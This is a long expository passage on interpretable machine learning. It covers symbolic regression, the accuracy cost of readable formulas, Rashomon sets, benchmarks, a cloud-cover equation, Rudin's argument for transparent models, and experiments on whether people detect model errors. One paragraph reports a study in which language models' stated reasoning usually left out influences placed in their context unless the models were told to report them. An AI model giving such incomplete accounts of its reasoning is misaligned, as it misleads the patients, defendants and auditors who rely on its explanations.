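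The long tails are a reason not to treat such a score as correct for everyone. If they reflect real differences, a formula that suits the average student will still be hard for some students, and an average rating will not show which ones. But both ML-PIE studies measured preference without also testing understanding, so readers may differ less in what they can do with a formula than the tails suggest.

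The sources of disagreement also call for different remedies. ML-PIE can adapt to some extent to differences in readers' training, which affect how they react to nesting, length and unfamiliar functions, but it is much less suited to differences in their knowledge. The 2021 network would give x₁₀ − x₁₁ and x₅ − x₁₂ the same score, since both have three nodes, one operation and two variables, even if a reader considered one sensible and the other discriminatory. The 2024 network could tell the variables apart, but feedback from students with no special knowledge of housing gave it little basis for doing so. No single score can serve the different purposes of an owner, an estate agent and an inspector, so anyone who calls a formula readable should specify for whom and for what task.

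No study has measured how far experts disagree about formulas in their own field. None of the dozens of readers in the ML-PIE experiments were subject experts, and only one expert rated the formulas in the COVID-19 competition. A few more epidemiologists could rate the same 24 formulas, without seeing the accuracy and simplicity scores, to give a first estimate of expert disagreement. They could also answer questions with right answers about each formula, which would show whether the experts who disagreed also understood it differently.

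## How much accuracy a readable formula costs

For a given dataset, kind of model and measure of complexity, raising the limit on complexity can only lower the minimum error on that dataset or leave it unchanged, because a higher limit only adds models to choose from. A Pareto front of error against complexity also slopes downwards by construction, because it excludes any formula that is longer without being more accurate. Even a front fitted to pure noise would slope downwards, so the slope alone does not justify the common assumption that a model has to give up accuracy to become readable.

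The accuracy lost to readability is the error on new data of the best formula a given reader can understand, minus that of the best model of any kind. This difference can be zero or negative. For example, the eight-node planetary formula fits the training data better than Kepler's law but predicts Uranus and Neptune worse. When the difference is positive, its importance depends on how quickly error rises toward the readable end of the front and whether the formulas there are accurate enough for the job. In the 2021 ML-PIE experiments, moving to the middle of the front raised the test error from about 22 to 29 on the housing data and hardly at all on the credit data.

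### Where the cost is small and where it is large

A readable formula loses little accuracy when the true relationship is short, as it is for the planets, because a longer formula has nothing more to capture. The loss is also small when the data are noisy, because noise hides the details that a flexible model could otherwise learn. With 20 readings from the cellar, even a real daily wave of 1 °C was not worth including. Finally, the loss is small when the inputs already mean something, because earlier researchers have done part of the calculation. If body mass index is an input, for example, the search does not have to find weight divided by height squared.

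Photographs are difficult to model with a short formula. A formula with 20 nodes can contain at most ten variables and constants, so it could use at most ten of the 40,000 pixels in a small 200 by 200 photograph. Shifting the camera slightly would change which part of the scene each of those pixels shows. Text is difficult for a similar reason, since the effect of a word depends on the words around it. A short formula could still use a meaningful summary, such as the diameter of a tumour in a scan, but a person or another model would have to measure it first.

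Short formulas are also inaccurate when an outcome depends on many weak influences. If an outcome is the sum of 100 independent inputs that vary equally, any ten of them account for a tenth of its variation. A 20-node formula has room for at most ten inputs, so its R² can't exceed 0.1. Interactions between inputs reduce accuracy further. *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (Beucler, Grundner and colleagues, 2024) compared models that predict how sunlight heats the air at 127 heights, using 26 quantities at each height. Under clear skies, even a linear model gave credible results. With several layers of cloud, light scatters between the layers, and both the linear model and the simpler neural networks failed. A network designed to pass information up and down the column, as light travels, matched much larger networks with a fraction of their parameters, but it was still not a readable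 formula.

### The Rashomon argument

Even when nobody knows the true relationship, there may be reason to expect a simple model to do well. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) starts from the observation that many models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

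For a class of models F, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training error L is within a chosen margin θ of the best:

Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the Rashomon set. If F is a large class of complicated models with a smaller class of simple models scattered through it, a high ratio makes it likely that some of the simple models are good.

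Semenova, Rudin and Parr first calculate how many simple models their accuracy guarantee requires if the simple models are drawn at random from the complicated ones. If 1 per cent of 100,000 complicated models are nearly optimal, 526 simple models are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99 per cent probability. If only 0.1 per cent are nearly optimal, it takes 5,156. They call the example artificial, and short formulas are not a random sample, because when there are many inputs, every short formula leaves out most of them.

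A second theorem replaces random sampling with two assumptions. The first is that if two models are a distance δ apart, their errors differ by at most K·δ for some fixed K. The second is that every good complicated model has a simple model within distance δ. Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models that predict new data about as well as they fit the training data.

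The assumptions alone imply that some simple model has an error at most K·δ higher than that of the best complicated model, however few other good models exist. The size of the Rashomon set determines how many such simple models there are to choose from, and having more helps someone who also wants a model to be fair or to use only trustworthy inputs. But anyone who believes in a steep trade-off between simplicity and accuracy would doubt the assumption that a simple model lies so close to the best one.

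A model that is "simple" in the theorem's sense may not be readable either. Semenova and colleagues list functions that are constant on each of N regions as one simple class. With d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so with ten inputs, halving it takes 1,024 times as many regions, too many for anyone to read.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. As an indirect test, they suggest running several standard methods and checking whether they perform about equally well. In their experiments, the methods tended to perform similarly when the Rashomon set was large, and accurate simple models existed in the same cases. Similar scores only hint that such a model exists, however, because several flexible methods could all find a pattern that no short formula can express. Rudin also uses the Rashomon effect in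 a wider argument against black-box models.

Noise may explain why Rashomon ratios are often large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace the connection in four steps for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient will develop a condition within a year:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and 20 per cent of the recorded answers then flip at random, its error rate rises to 26 per cent and the variance of its errors from 0.09 to 0.19.
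2. Greater variance widens the gap between performance on training data and on new data.
3. Analysts notice the gap when they test on held-back data, and they switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one.

They demonstrated the last step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. When they added noise to four real datasets, the trees that did best on held-back data were shallower. Noise reduces the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model because it makes the complicated model harder to learn, not because it improves the simple one. A larger dataset can restore the complicated model's advantage.

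### What the benchmarks measured

The first version of SRBench, in 2021, compared 14 symbolic regression methods with standard machine-learning models on more than 200 datasets. It established a common way to run the programs, but its averages are a weak guide to how much accuracy is lost by using a readable formula. Aldeia and colleagues point out that half of the datasets without a known formula were variants of the Friedman problems. These are artificial, so performance on them is little evidence of how a method performs on real data.

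For their 2025 revision, Aldeia and colleagues grouped the old datasets by size and difficulty and chose 12 contrasting ones, at most a quarter of them Friedman problems. They added 12 scientific datasets and ran 25 symbolic regression methods 30 times on each of the 24. Every method had up to six hours for tuning and one hour for the final search. The headline scores on the 12 older datasets use the best test result of the 30 runs, so they overstate the typical performance of all the methods.

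Formulas found for the scientific datasets can be compared with accepted laws. For seven of these datasets, the table shows the R² and size of the formula that came closest to the accepted one on those two measures.

| Dataset | Nodes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Hubble (speeds and distances of galaxies) | 3 | 0.86 |
| Tully–Fisher (rotation and brightness of galaxies) | 3 | 0.93 |
| Leavitt (periods and brightness of pulsating stars) | 3 | 0.97 |
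| Bode (spacing of the planets) | 8 | 1.00 |
| Newton (gravity) | 16 | 0.90 |
| Planck (radiation from hot bodies) | 24 | 1.00 |
| Supernovae (brightness over time) | 29 | 1.00 |

On almost every scientific dataset, no method found a formula that was both shorter and more accurate than the accepted one. More accurate formulas were longer, and for the noisy measurements by Hubble and by Tully and Fisher, Aldeia and colleagues think the extra accuracy often came from fitting the noise. In such cases, choosing the short law may sacrifice no real accuracy. But the collection favours short formulas, because scientists had already found them for most of these datasets.

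*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is a better test on everyday data. It compares 16 methods commonly called interpretable on 216 real datasets, 137 of them with a numerical outcome. The symbolic regression method is PySR, which runs on these 137. The main alternative to it is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds a curve for each input from many small decision trees and adds the curves together, sometimes with terms for pairs of inputs.

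The EBM had the best average rank. PySR was in the next group, with another additive model built from neural networks and a form of polynomial regression that often produced long formulas. Decision trees and linear models ranked lower. PySR and the EBM did not differ significantly in a second test, which took into account the size of the differences in R² as well as their direction. Both results could hold if the EBM wins more often but usually by a small margin. PySR and the EBM also stayed near the top when the test data came from a range of outcomes missing from the training data.

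PySR did especially well on small datasets but relatively worse as the number of rows grew. Longer searches did not help, and the formulas stayed small even when there were enough data to support larger ones. According to the study, PySR's rule for choosing a formula from the front may therefore be too strict. If so, part of the measured loss of accuracy comes from that rule rather than from using a formula.

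Noise hurt a method that copies the nearest known cases but did not otherwise noticeably change the ranking. This does not contradict Semenova and colleagues, because every method in the comparison was already fairly simple. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 benchmark includes an ordinary tree ensemble, such as a random forest, or a large neural network. The closest model to a tree ensemble is the EBM, which is restricted by its additive structure. The results therefore show that a formula can compete with other readable models, but they do not measure how far all of these models fall short of a black box.

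### An equation for cloud cover

*Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (Grundner, Beucler and colleagues, 2023) directly compares formulas with unrestricted networks on a problem from climate science. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes, typically 50 to 100 km wide, and need a rule for estimating how much of each box is cloudy. The researchers looked for a better rule for the ICON climate model. They took data from simulations with a grid spacing of about 2.5 km, detailed enough to represent storms, and averaged it over boxes 80 km wide.

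The researchers first trained neural networks to find the most useful of 24 inputs. The top five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the change in humidity with height. They gave these to two genetic programs, PySR and GP-GOMEA, which produced about 600 formulas. They then selected formulas that had an R² above 0.9, looked interpretable and satisfied most of seven physical constraints, such as predicting no clouds where there is no water or ice.

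The table shows models on or near their Pareto front, with cloud cover measured in percentage points. The network sizes are estimates based on their published layers, and some error values are converted from R².

| Model | Inputs | Fitted constants | MSE | Typical error (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best polynomial | up to 10 | up to 12 | 191 | 13.8 | 0.89 |
| GP-GOMEA formula | 3 | 9 | 160 | 12.6 | 0.91 |
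| Simpler PySR formula | 5 | 10 | 107 | 10.3 | 0.94 |
| Chosen PySR formula | 5 | 11 | 104 | 10.2 | 0.94 |
| Small network | 4 | about 1,000 | 97 | 9.8 | 0.94 |
| Small network | 5 | about 1,000 | 66 | 8.1 | 0.96 |
| Largest-input network | 24 | about 10,000 | 31 | 5.5 | 0.98 |

Along the front, error falls sharply from nine to ten constants and much more slowly after that. The chosen formula trails the best network by only 0.04 in R², but its mean squared error is 3.4 times as high. About half of that gap is due to the formula's shape, since a network with the same five inputs has a mean squared error of 66. The other half is due to inputs the formula does not use. Beucler and colleagues report that the rule already in ICON had typical errors of up to 25 points on these data, even after they retuned it.

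Rewritten in physical terms, the chosen formula needs only ten fitted constants, plus the average humidity and temperature of the training data:

cloud cover = 0.4435 + 1.159·(h − 0.6025) − 0.0145·(T − 257.06) + 2.03·(h − 0.6025)² + 0.00066·(T − 257.06)²·(h − 0.6025)
+ 584.8³·(g + 0.003)·g²
− 1/(w/1.157 + i/0.307 + 1.06)

Here h is relative humidity as a fraction, T is temperature in kelvin and g is the change in h per metre of height. Cloud water w and cloud ice i are in milligrams per kilogram of air. The program limits the result to between 0 and 1 and sets it to 0 if the box contains no water or ice.

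The first line describes the effects of humidity and temperature. Near average conditions, one more percentage point of humidity adds about 1.2 points of cloud cover, and one more degree removes about 1.5. Grundner and colleagues found that this line fails in very dry air, where the squared term dominates and predicted cloud cover rises as the air gets drier. They set the derivative to zero to find the humidity at which this begins, and replaced any lower humidity with that value. The correction affects about 1 per cent of cases and does not reduce accuracy. The 24-input network has a similar fault above 95 per cent humidity, which would be hard to correct in the same way.

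Readers can check the formula for other faults themselves. One of the seven constraints is that cloud cover should not increase with temperature, and Grundner and colleagues note that the formula does not guarantee this everywhere. Differentiating the first line shows that warming already increases the predicted cloud cover slightly at 24 °C and 90 per cent humidity.

The second line contributes most when humidity falls by 20 percentage points per 100 metres of height. Humidity drops this sharply above the thin, low clouds that cover parts of the oceans, and climate models have long underestimated these clouds. Yet removing the second line raises the mean squared error by only 18, compared with 119 for the last line and 1,300 for the first. A search for an even shorter formula could easily have dropped the line that detects these clouds. The detailed simulations also distort shallow clouds,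 as Grundner and colleagues warn, so this line may partly describe the simulations and not the atmosphere.

In the last line, a given amount of ice counts for nearly four times as much as the same amount of water. This was puzzling, because in the detailed simulation a small cell counts as cloudy above a fixed threshold, whether it contains ice or water. Ice counts for more because it is spread more thinly, so the same average amount covers more cells. All six PySR formulas in the paper contain this term, with ice counting 3.3 to 3.8 times as much as water, and all have a mean squared error between 104 and 112. They differ more in how they use the humidity gradient, which acts alone in some and combines with temperature, humidity or cloud water in others.

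When data were scarce, the readable formula was more accurate than the neural networks. Grundner and colleagues applied both the formula and the networks to ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. None of the models worked well without retuning. After retuning on a single column of air at one moment, the chosen formula had a median error of 148, compared with about 200 for the best networks. With a year of data, the networks with five and six inputs again had lower errors than the formula, by about 35.

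Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, built the formula into the atmosphere component of the ICON climate model, retuned 24 parameters automatically and simulated the years 1979 to 1999. The error in cloud cover was 15.4 per cent lower worldwide and 75.8 per cent lower over the Southern Ocean than in the standard version, tuned in the same way, but an existing overestimate over Canada and Greenland got worse. The experiment shows that a formula from the readable end of the front could improve on the existing rule. It does not measure how much accuracy was lost by choosing a readable formula, because it did not include a version with a neural network.

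### The cost depends on the measure of readability

The cloud-cover front measures complexity by the number of fitted constants. Grundner and colleagues chose this measure because it applies to both formulas and networks, but they point out that it rates a·x as no simpler than sin(e^(a·x)). Beucler and colleagues also consider the number of inputs, and by that measure no formula is on the front. The network with four inputs is slightly more accurate than the chosen formula with five, and a network with three inputs easily beats the GP-GOMEA formula with three. A chart of error against number of inputs would show no advantage for the formulas, although they are the only models in the comparison that led to the explanation about ice.

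The chosen formula does, however, have 52 nodes in its physical form (counting a square as one operation), far more than the 10 or 20 at which Aldeia expects readers to struggle. Climate scientists can still interpret it, because it separates into parts and they know what the inputs mean. The node count also depends on which quantities are treated as inputs. Grundner and colleagues calculate relative humidity, h, from pressure, temperature and moisture with a 16-node expression. Writing out that expression wherever h appears would lengthen the formula to 97 nodes without changing its predictions.

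The readability score from the 2020 quiz does not solve the problem, because it rates sin(sin(cot x)) as easier to read (57.6) than the cloud formula (45.0). The score is unreliable for a formula this long, but a search that used it would still favour the nested sines.

Two versions of the cloud formula give the clearest evidence that having fewer nodes doesn't make a formula easier to interpret. The paper lists a physical version with 52 nodes and an expanded version with 50, which has terms such as 4,224.6·h and 18.96·T. Both make the same predictions, apart from rounding. But 4,224.6 is the effect of humidity, in percentage points of cloud cover, in completely dry air at absolute zero, which isn't useful to know. The corresponding constant in the physical version, 1.159, is the effect of humidity under average conditions. A chart of error against node count would still show the expanded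 version as simpler, with the same error.

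## The argument for transparent models, premise by premise

Grundner and colleagues could correct their cloud formula's behaviour in very dry air because they could read the formula and see where it went wrong. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that this kind of openness is essential when a model helps to decide whether a defendant goes to jail or a patient gets treatment. The best-known version of the argument comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which a journal published in 2019. In outline, it runs:

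1. People must be able to check the models behind high-stakes decisions.
2. Post-hoc explanations of black-box models are not faithful to those models.
3. Transparent models are often as accurate as black-box models.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore rely on transparent models.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a complete model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for

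- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and false alarms. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. The penalty is much like parsimony pressure in genetic programming. Unlike genetic programming, CORELS also proves that no other list of rules scores better, and it did this in under a minute on these data.

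More inputs also create more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes determined who got bail.

COMPAS supports the case against secret models, but it is not an example of a model too complicated to follow. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. Publishing the formula would therefore answer much of the case against COMPAS without anyone having to build a simpler model.

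### Is it enough to test a model?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London rejects the demand for explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for decades without knowing how they worked, and plausible theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be wrong. London concludes that medicine should insist on evidence that a model is accurate and reliable in use, and should not give up accuracy for explanation. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, describe healthcare researchers who took a similar view and made a prediction tool accountable by other means.

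The comparison with drugs has a weakness, because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model may depend on a quirk of the hospital that supplied its data. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from one type of machine. Tests on more images from the same hospital could have made the network look accurate. But a trial in a hospital with different equipment would have exposed the problem without anyone reading the model. London's position therefore still holds if the tests are broad enough and hospitals repeat them when conditions change.

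Testing a model is less helpful to someone who must combine its prediction with other facts. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Judges could learn this from a list of the inputs, but to judge how far the charge should raise or lower the risk, they would also need to see how the score weighs those inputs.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) makes a more general objection. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) summarises it as a criticism of the whole "black-box problem", on the grounds that words such as "interpretability" are too imprecise to identify what is wrong with a model. Krishnan adds that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination, which they can often achieve more directly. The review replies that researchers can interpret even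 deep neural networks in various respects, but this reply uses the word whose meaning Krishnan disputes. Definitions such as simulatability are a better answer because a test can show whether a model meets them. However, they do not answer Krishnan's point about more direct methods. For example, an auditor can check whether a model treats two groups differently by comparing its errors for each group, and this works equally well for a formula and a neural network.

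### Can an explanation be faithful?

Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations is partly logical. An explanation that always matched a black box could replace it, and any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matches the black box in 90 per cent of cases, a defendant cannot tell whether their own case is among the other 10 per cent.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a second model can reproduce many of the scores by using race as a stand-in for them.

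The logical argument applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. Other explanations make a narrower claim, which can be exactly true. If a bank tells an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan, the bank can confirm this by rerunning the model with the lower debt. Rudin objects that the smallest sufficient change differs from person to person, and that knowing it does not help anyone weigh facts outside the database. These are good reasons to call such an explanation incomplete, but they do not make it unfaithful. Rudin also proposes calling many post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions", and accepts that they can be useful.

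The X-ray example also supports the defenders of post-hoc methods, since Rudin writes that even an explained black box would have revealed the reliance on "portable". A map of the pixels that influenced the network is well suited to finding a fault like that, but it shows much less about how the network uses those pixels. In another of Rudin's examples, the map of evidence for a photograph showing a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence for it showing a flute.

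Language models now supply explanations of their own, but these can have omissions that are hard to notice. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) placed influences in the context given to 11 models and checked whether their stated reasoning acknowledged them. It did so 20.7 per cent of the time by default and 100 per cent of the time when the models were explicitly told to report such influences. The paper therefore attributes the omissions to the models' default behaviour rather than a lack of ability. An auditor who knows to ask about these influences may get a full answer, but a patient or defendant who reads the default explanation will usually not learn what is missing.

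According to *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023), explanations can raise more questions than they answer, and interpretability is not enough by itself to achieve what people usually want from it.

### How far the claim about accuracy goes

Rudin claims only that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as ages and numbers of arrests. The evidence in the previous section also suggests that readable models often lose little accuracy on such data. For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning is far ahead and recommends building some interpretability into the networks. Duke Magazine describes a breast-cancer system from Rudin's group that compares a scan with a bank of other scans and shows the radiologist the ones it used for comparison.

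Part of the evidence comes from Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid, where the data included inspection reports, repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. Much larger improvements came from reading the results to find and correct mistakes in the data. The most accurate models in the end were short. If a team can repeat this cycle, a readable model may become more accurate than a black box would have been. A benchmark that gives every method the same finished table cannot measure this advantage.

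Rudin has kept to this position. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. In a keynote reported by INFORMS (2026), Rudin based the argument on the Rashomon effect, which lets users choose a simple model that fits what they know about the subject. AIhub's interview with Rudin, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), mentions that the group's algorithms already predict seizures and help in crime detection.

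Rudin's experience covers healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, but it is not a systematic sample of high-stakes problems. Matching COMPAS is also a low standard if COMPAS predicts poorly. Rudin partly answers this by citing studies in which standard machine-learning methods did no better than interpretable ones at predicting new arrests. That could mean arrests are hard to predict from the available data, in which case noise would explain why three rules are enough.

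Rudin derives two possible laws from these premises. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A seller could comply by looking half-heartedly for such a model and finding none. A regulator could seldom prove that none exists, because the search for short models is hard in the worst case. The weaker law would make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would have to try some. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who also says that lawmakers could require interpretable models wherever performance is equal. Kayser-Bril sees the obstacle as commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads.

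A system can use readable rules for some decisions and another method for the rest. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested a system for routing kidneys from deceased donors with two sets of readable rules. A set certifies an action only if that action would have the lowest loss across the whole range of uncertainty. The system follows an action when at least one set certifies it and the other does not disagree. The rules settled 93.5 per cent of cases, though this figure does not measure how often they were right. The other cases went to individual review, which the study represented with the decision of a black-box model. One of the two sets approximates a random forest, a collection of many decision trees, but because the rules themselves make the decision, nobody has to trust that they match the forest.

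### What a formula adds

A formula from symbolic regression avoids the problem of faithfulness because it is the complete model, the same equation that the computer evaluates. Ferguson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare*, call the method largely overlooked in medicine and recommend it because it aims for both accuracy and interpretability. But a formula can be too long to understand, so some researchers apply post-hoc explanation methods to the formulas themselves.

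Aldeia and de França tested this on 100 equations from the Feynman Lectures. They generated 1,000 noiseless data points for each equation, fitted the data with ten methods, including two symbolic regression programs, and applied eight explanation methods to the fitted models. Because they knew the true equations, they could compare each explanation of a fitted model with the same method's explanation of the true equation.

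The two symbolic regression programs, Operon and ITEA, were the most accurate of the ten methods. Together they recovered the exact equation in about 42 per cent of cases, although both found it in only 7 per cent. Operon's formulas had a median size of 50 nodes and ITEA's had 100, well above the 10 or 20 nodes that may already strain a reader. Operon attaches a coefficient to every variable and adds a scale and an offset to the whole formula. This turns Kepler's law, a·√a, into

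c₀ + c₁·(c₂·a)·√(c₃·a)

which has 12 nodes instead of four. Three of its constants do the work of one, so some of the length in such formulas may be easy to remove.

Explanation methods can summarise a long formula, but they measure different things. Partial effects are the formula's derivatives, which give the effect of a small change in each input. SHAP divides the difference between the actual prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. For the formula x·y, with independent inputs that average zero, the prediction at x = 2 and y = 3 is 6. The partial effects are 3 for x and 2 for y, because each input multiplies changes in the other. SHAP assigns 3 to each input, because knowing either one alone leaves the expected prediction at zero, so the 6 is split equally. Both results are correct, but a reader who sees only a ranking of inputs would conclude from the partial effects that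 x matters more, and from SHAP that the two matter equally.

On the Feynman equations, explanations of the two programs' formulas were closer to the truth than explanations of most other models, even when the formula was not the true one. SHAP also worked fairly well on black boxes. However, some of the scores are inflated for every method. On one measure of overall importance, where 1 is perfect agreement with the truth, random guesses scored about 0.85.

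The explanations were much worse on four harder problems. In one of them, the output is 6.87 + 11·cos(7.23·x³), and the data contain four other inputs that have no effect. A typical ITEA formula for this problem is a sum of nine cosines that uses all five inputs, with terms such as −0.308·cos(x·w⁴/(y·z³·v⁴)). At some points, its derivatives assign no importance to x and a large value to an irrelevant input. The derivatives are correct for this formula, but the formula misrepresents how the output depends on the inputs.

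An explanation can mislead even when the formula is accurate. On another of the hard problems, ITEA's formulas had almost no error and their derivatives pointed in the right direction, but SHAP's importances mostly pointed in the wrong one. A reader who needs SHAP to understand a 100-node formula therefore depends again on a separate explanation that may mislead, which Rudin wanted to avoid.

### Do people catch more errors with a readable model?

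Rudin's argument also needs the unlisted assumption that people who can see how a model works will notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

The participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. Some were given a model with two inputs and others one with eight. Half of each group could see the coefficients, which in the two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone got the same predictions for nearly all the flats, so differences in their answers came from how the model looked.

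In the first experiment, people practised on 10 flats and then judged 12 more. For each of the 12, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, far too much for such a small flat, so a careful person should have estimated a price well below its prediction.

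People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, as expected if it was more simulatable. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary flats, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On the strange flat, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model less than people who could not. The table gives this gap in standard deviations, converted approximately from the published test statistics.

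| Experiment | People compared | How much less people corrected a visible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4. Two strange flats, no warning | 397 | 0.37 and 0.35 |
| 4. Two strange flats, with a warning | 403 | 0.00 and 0.17 (not significant) |

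Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the coefficients gave them too much to look at. In the third experiment, people had estimated every price before they saw the model, which may have made them consider each flat carefully. In the fourth, some people saw a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the message, the gap disappeared for one of the unusual flats and fell from 0.35 to 0.17 for the other, though the second drop could be due to chance.

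These effects are modest, and they come from lay people using one kind of model on one task. But the assumption behind Rudin's argument predicts an effect in the opposite direction, which none of the four experiments found.

The study also contains an example of transparency working well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the strange flat by reading the coefficients, from which they could see that the model would put far too high a price on extra bathrooms. Examining a model before anyone uses it, with time to look for inputs that would break it, is a different task from judging one case after another with the model's answer already on the screen. The experiments count against the idea that transparency protects people doing the second task, but not against using it to help with the first. Much of what Rudin describes, such as the repairs to the New York data, is work of the first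 kind.

Newer experiments have not found a clear benefit for people judging individual cases either. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people shown a transparent model made slightly smaller errors on average than those shown a black box, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) studied people checking a program that translates questions into database queries. Those who saw the least about how the program worked were more cautious about accepting its answers, while those who saw the most found the explanations complicated. The explanations helped this last group with hard questions but not with the hardest.

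In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), people decided whether to accept an image model's answers and could steer which parts of the picture it used. They judged correctly 87 per cent of the time when the model was right but only 59 per cent when it was wrong, which is not much better than guessing. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this difference.

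*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) more directly measures the ability to find errors. It uses a model of bicycle demand trained on data with deliberate gaps. Participants must identify the input ranges where the model does badly, and the right answers are the ranges where its predictions differ most from those of a model trained on all the data. General knowledge about cycling is not enough, so the score reflects what people have learned about this model. The same design would suit formulas from symbolic regression, whose readers may have to interpret nested functions as well as coefficients.

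### A formula for resistant hypertension

A study of high blood pressure gives a hospital example of the argument. In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023) wanted to find patients whom doctors should screen for primary aldosteronism, a treatable hormonal disorder that affects up to about 1 per cent of US adults and often goes undiagnosed. Guidelines recommend screening people with resistant hypertension, which is blood pressure that stays high on three types of drug or needs four to control it.

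The data came from the records of 1,200 primary care patients in Pennsylvania, with 331 inputs for each. A physician read the patients' charts and decided who had the condition, and a second physician looked at the unclear cases. The symbolic regression program, FEAT, used genetic programming to build yes-or-no conditions from the inputs and combined them in a weighted sum. It was trained on 899 patients and tested on 300 others.

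| Method | AUPRC | AUROC | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.96 | 119,760 |
| FEAT | 0.78 | 0.93 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, all inputs | 0.78 | 0.91 | 331 |
| Logistic regression, fewer inputs | 0.74 | 0.87 | 130 |
| Single decision tree | 0.24 | 0.47 | 67 |

AUROC is the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. AUPRC summarises the share of flagged patients who have the condition as the cut-off varies, and random scores would get about 0.24 on these patients. For two easier tasks, finding hypertension of any kind and finding hypertension with low potassium, FEAT's formulas had sizes of only 18 and 8 and were about as accurate as the random forest.

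For resistant hypertension, La Cava and colleagues say the formula's loss of accuracy is small and outweighed by the gain in interpretability. They cite the average AUPRC from repeated splits of the training data, which was 0.69 for the formula and 0.75 for the forest. On the test set the gap was twice as large (0.12), although with 300 patients both figures are uncertain. If the gap is real, Rudin's stronger law would not apply, because the formula would not be equally accurate, and the forest would be preferable under London's principle.

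At the chosen cut-off, 70 per cent of the patients the formula flags have resistant hypertension, and it flags 62 per cent of all patients with the condition. Among 2,000 primary care patients, about 150 would have resistant hypertension. The formula would flag 133 people, 93 of them correctly, and miss 57 who have the condition. About 19 of those flagged would have the hormonal disorder.

The whole formula fits in a short table:

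| Item in the patient's record | Points |
|---|---|
| More than one visit while on three types of blood-pressure drug | +1.33 |
| Average systolic pressure of at least 128.6 mmHg | +0.95 |
| Typically more than 1.25 visits a year while on four or more types | +0.49 |
| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in the notes | +0.42 |
| Highest blood calcium above 10.1 mg/dL | +0.40 |
| Variation in yearly visits while on two types (standard deviation) | −0.52 per visit |

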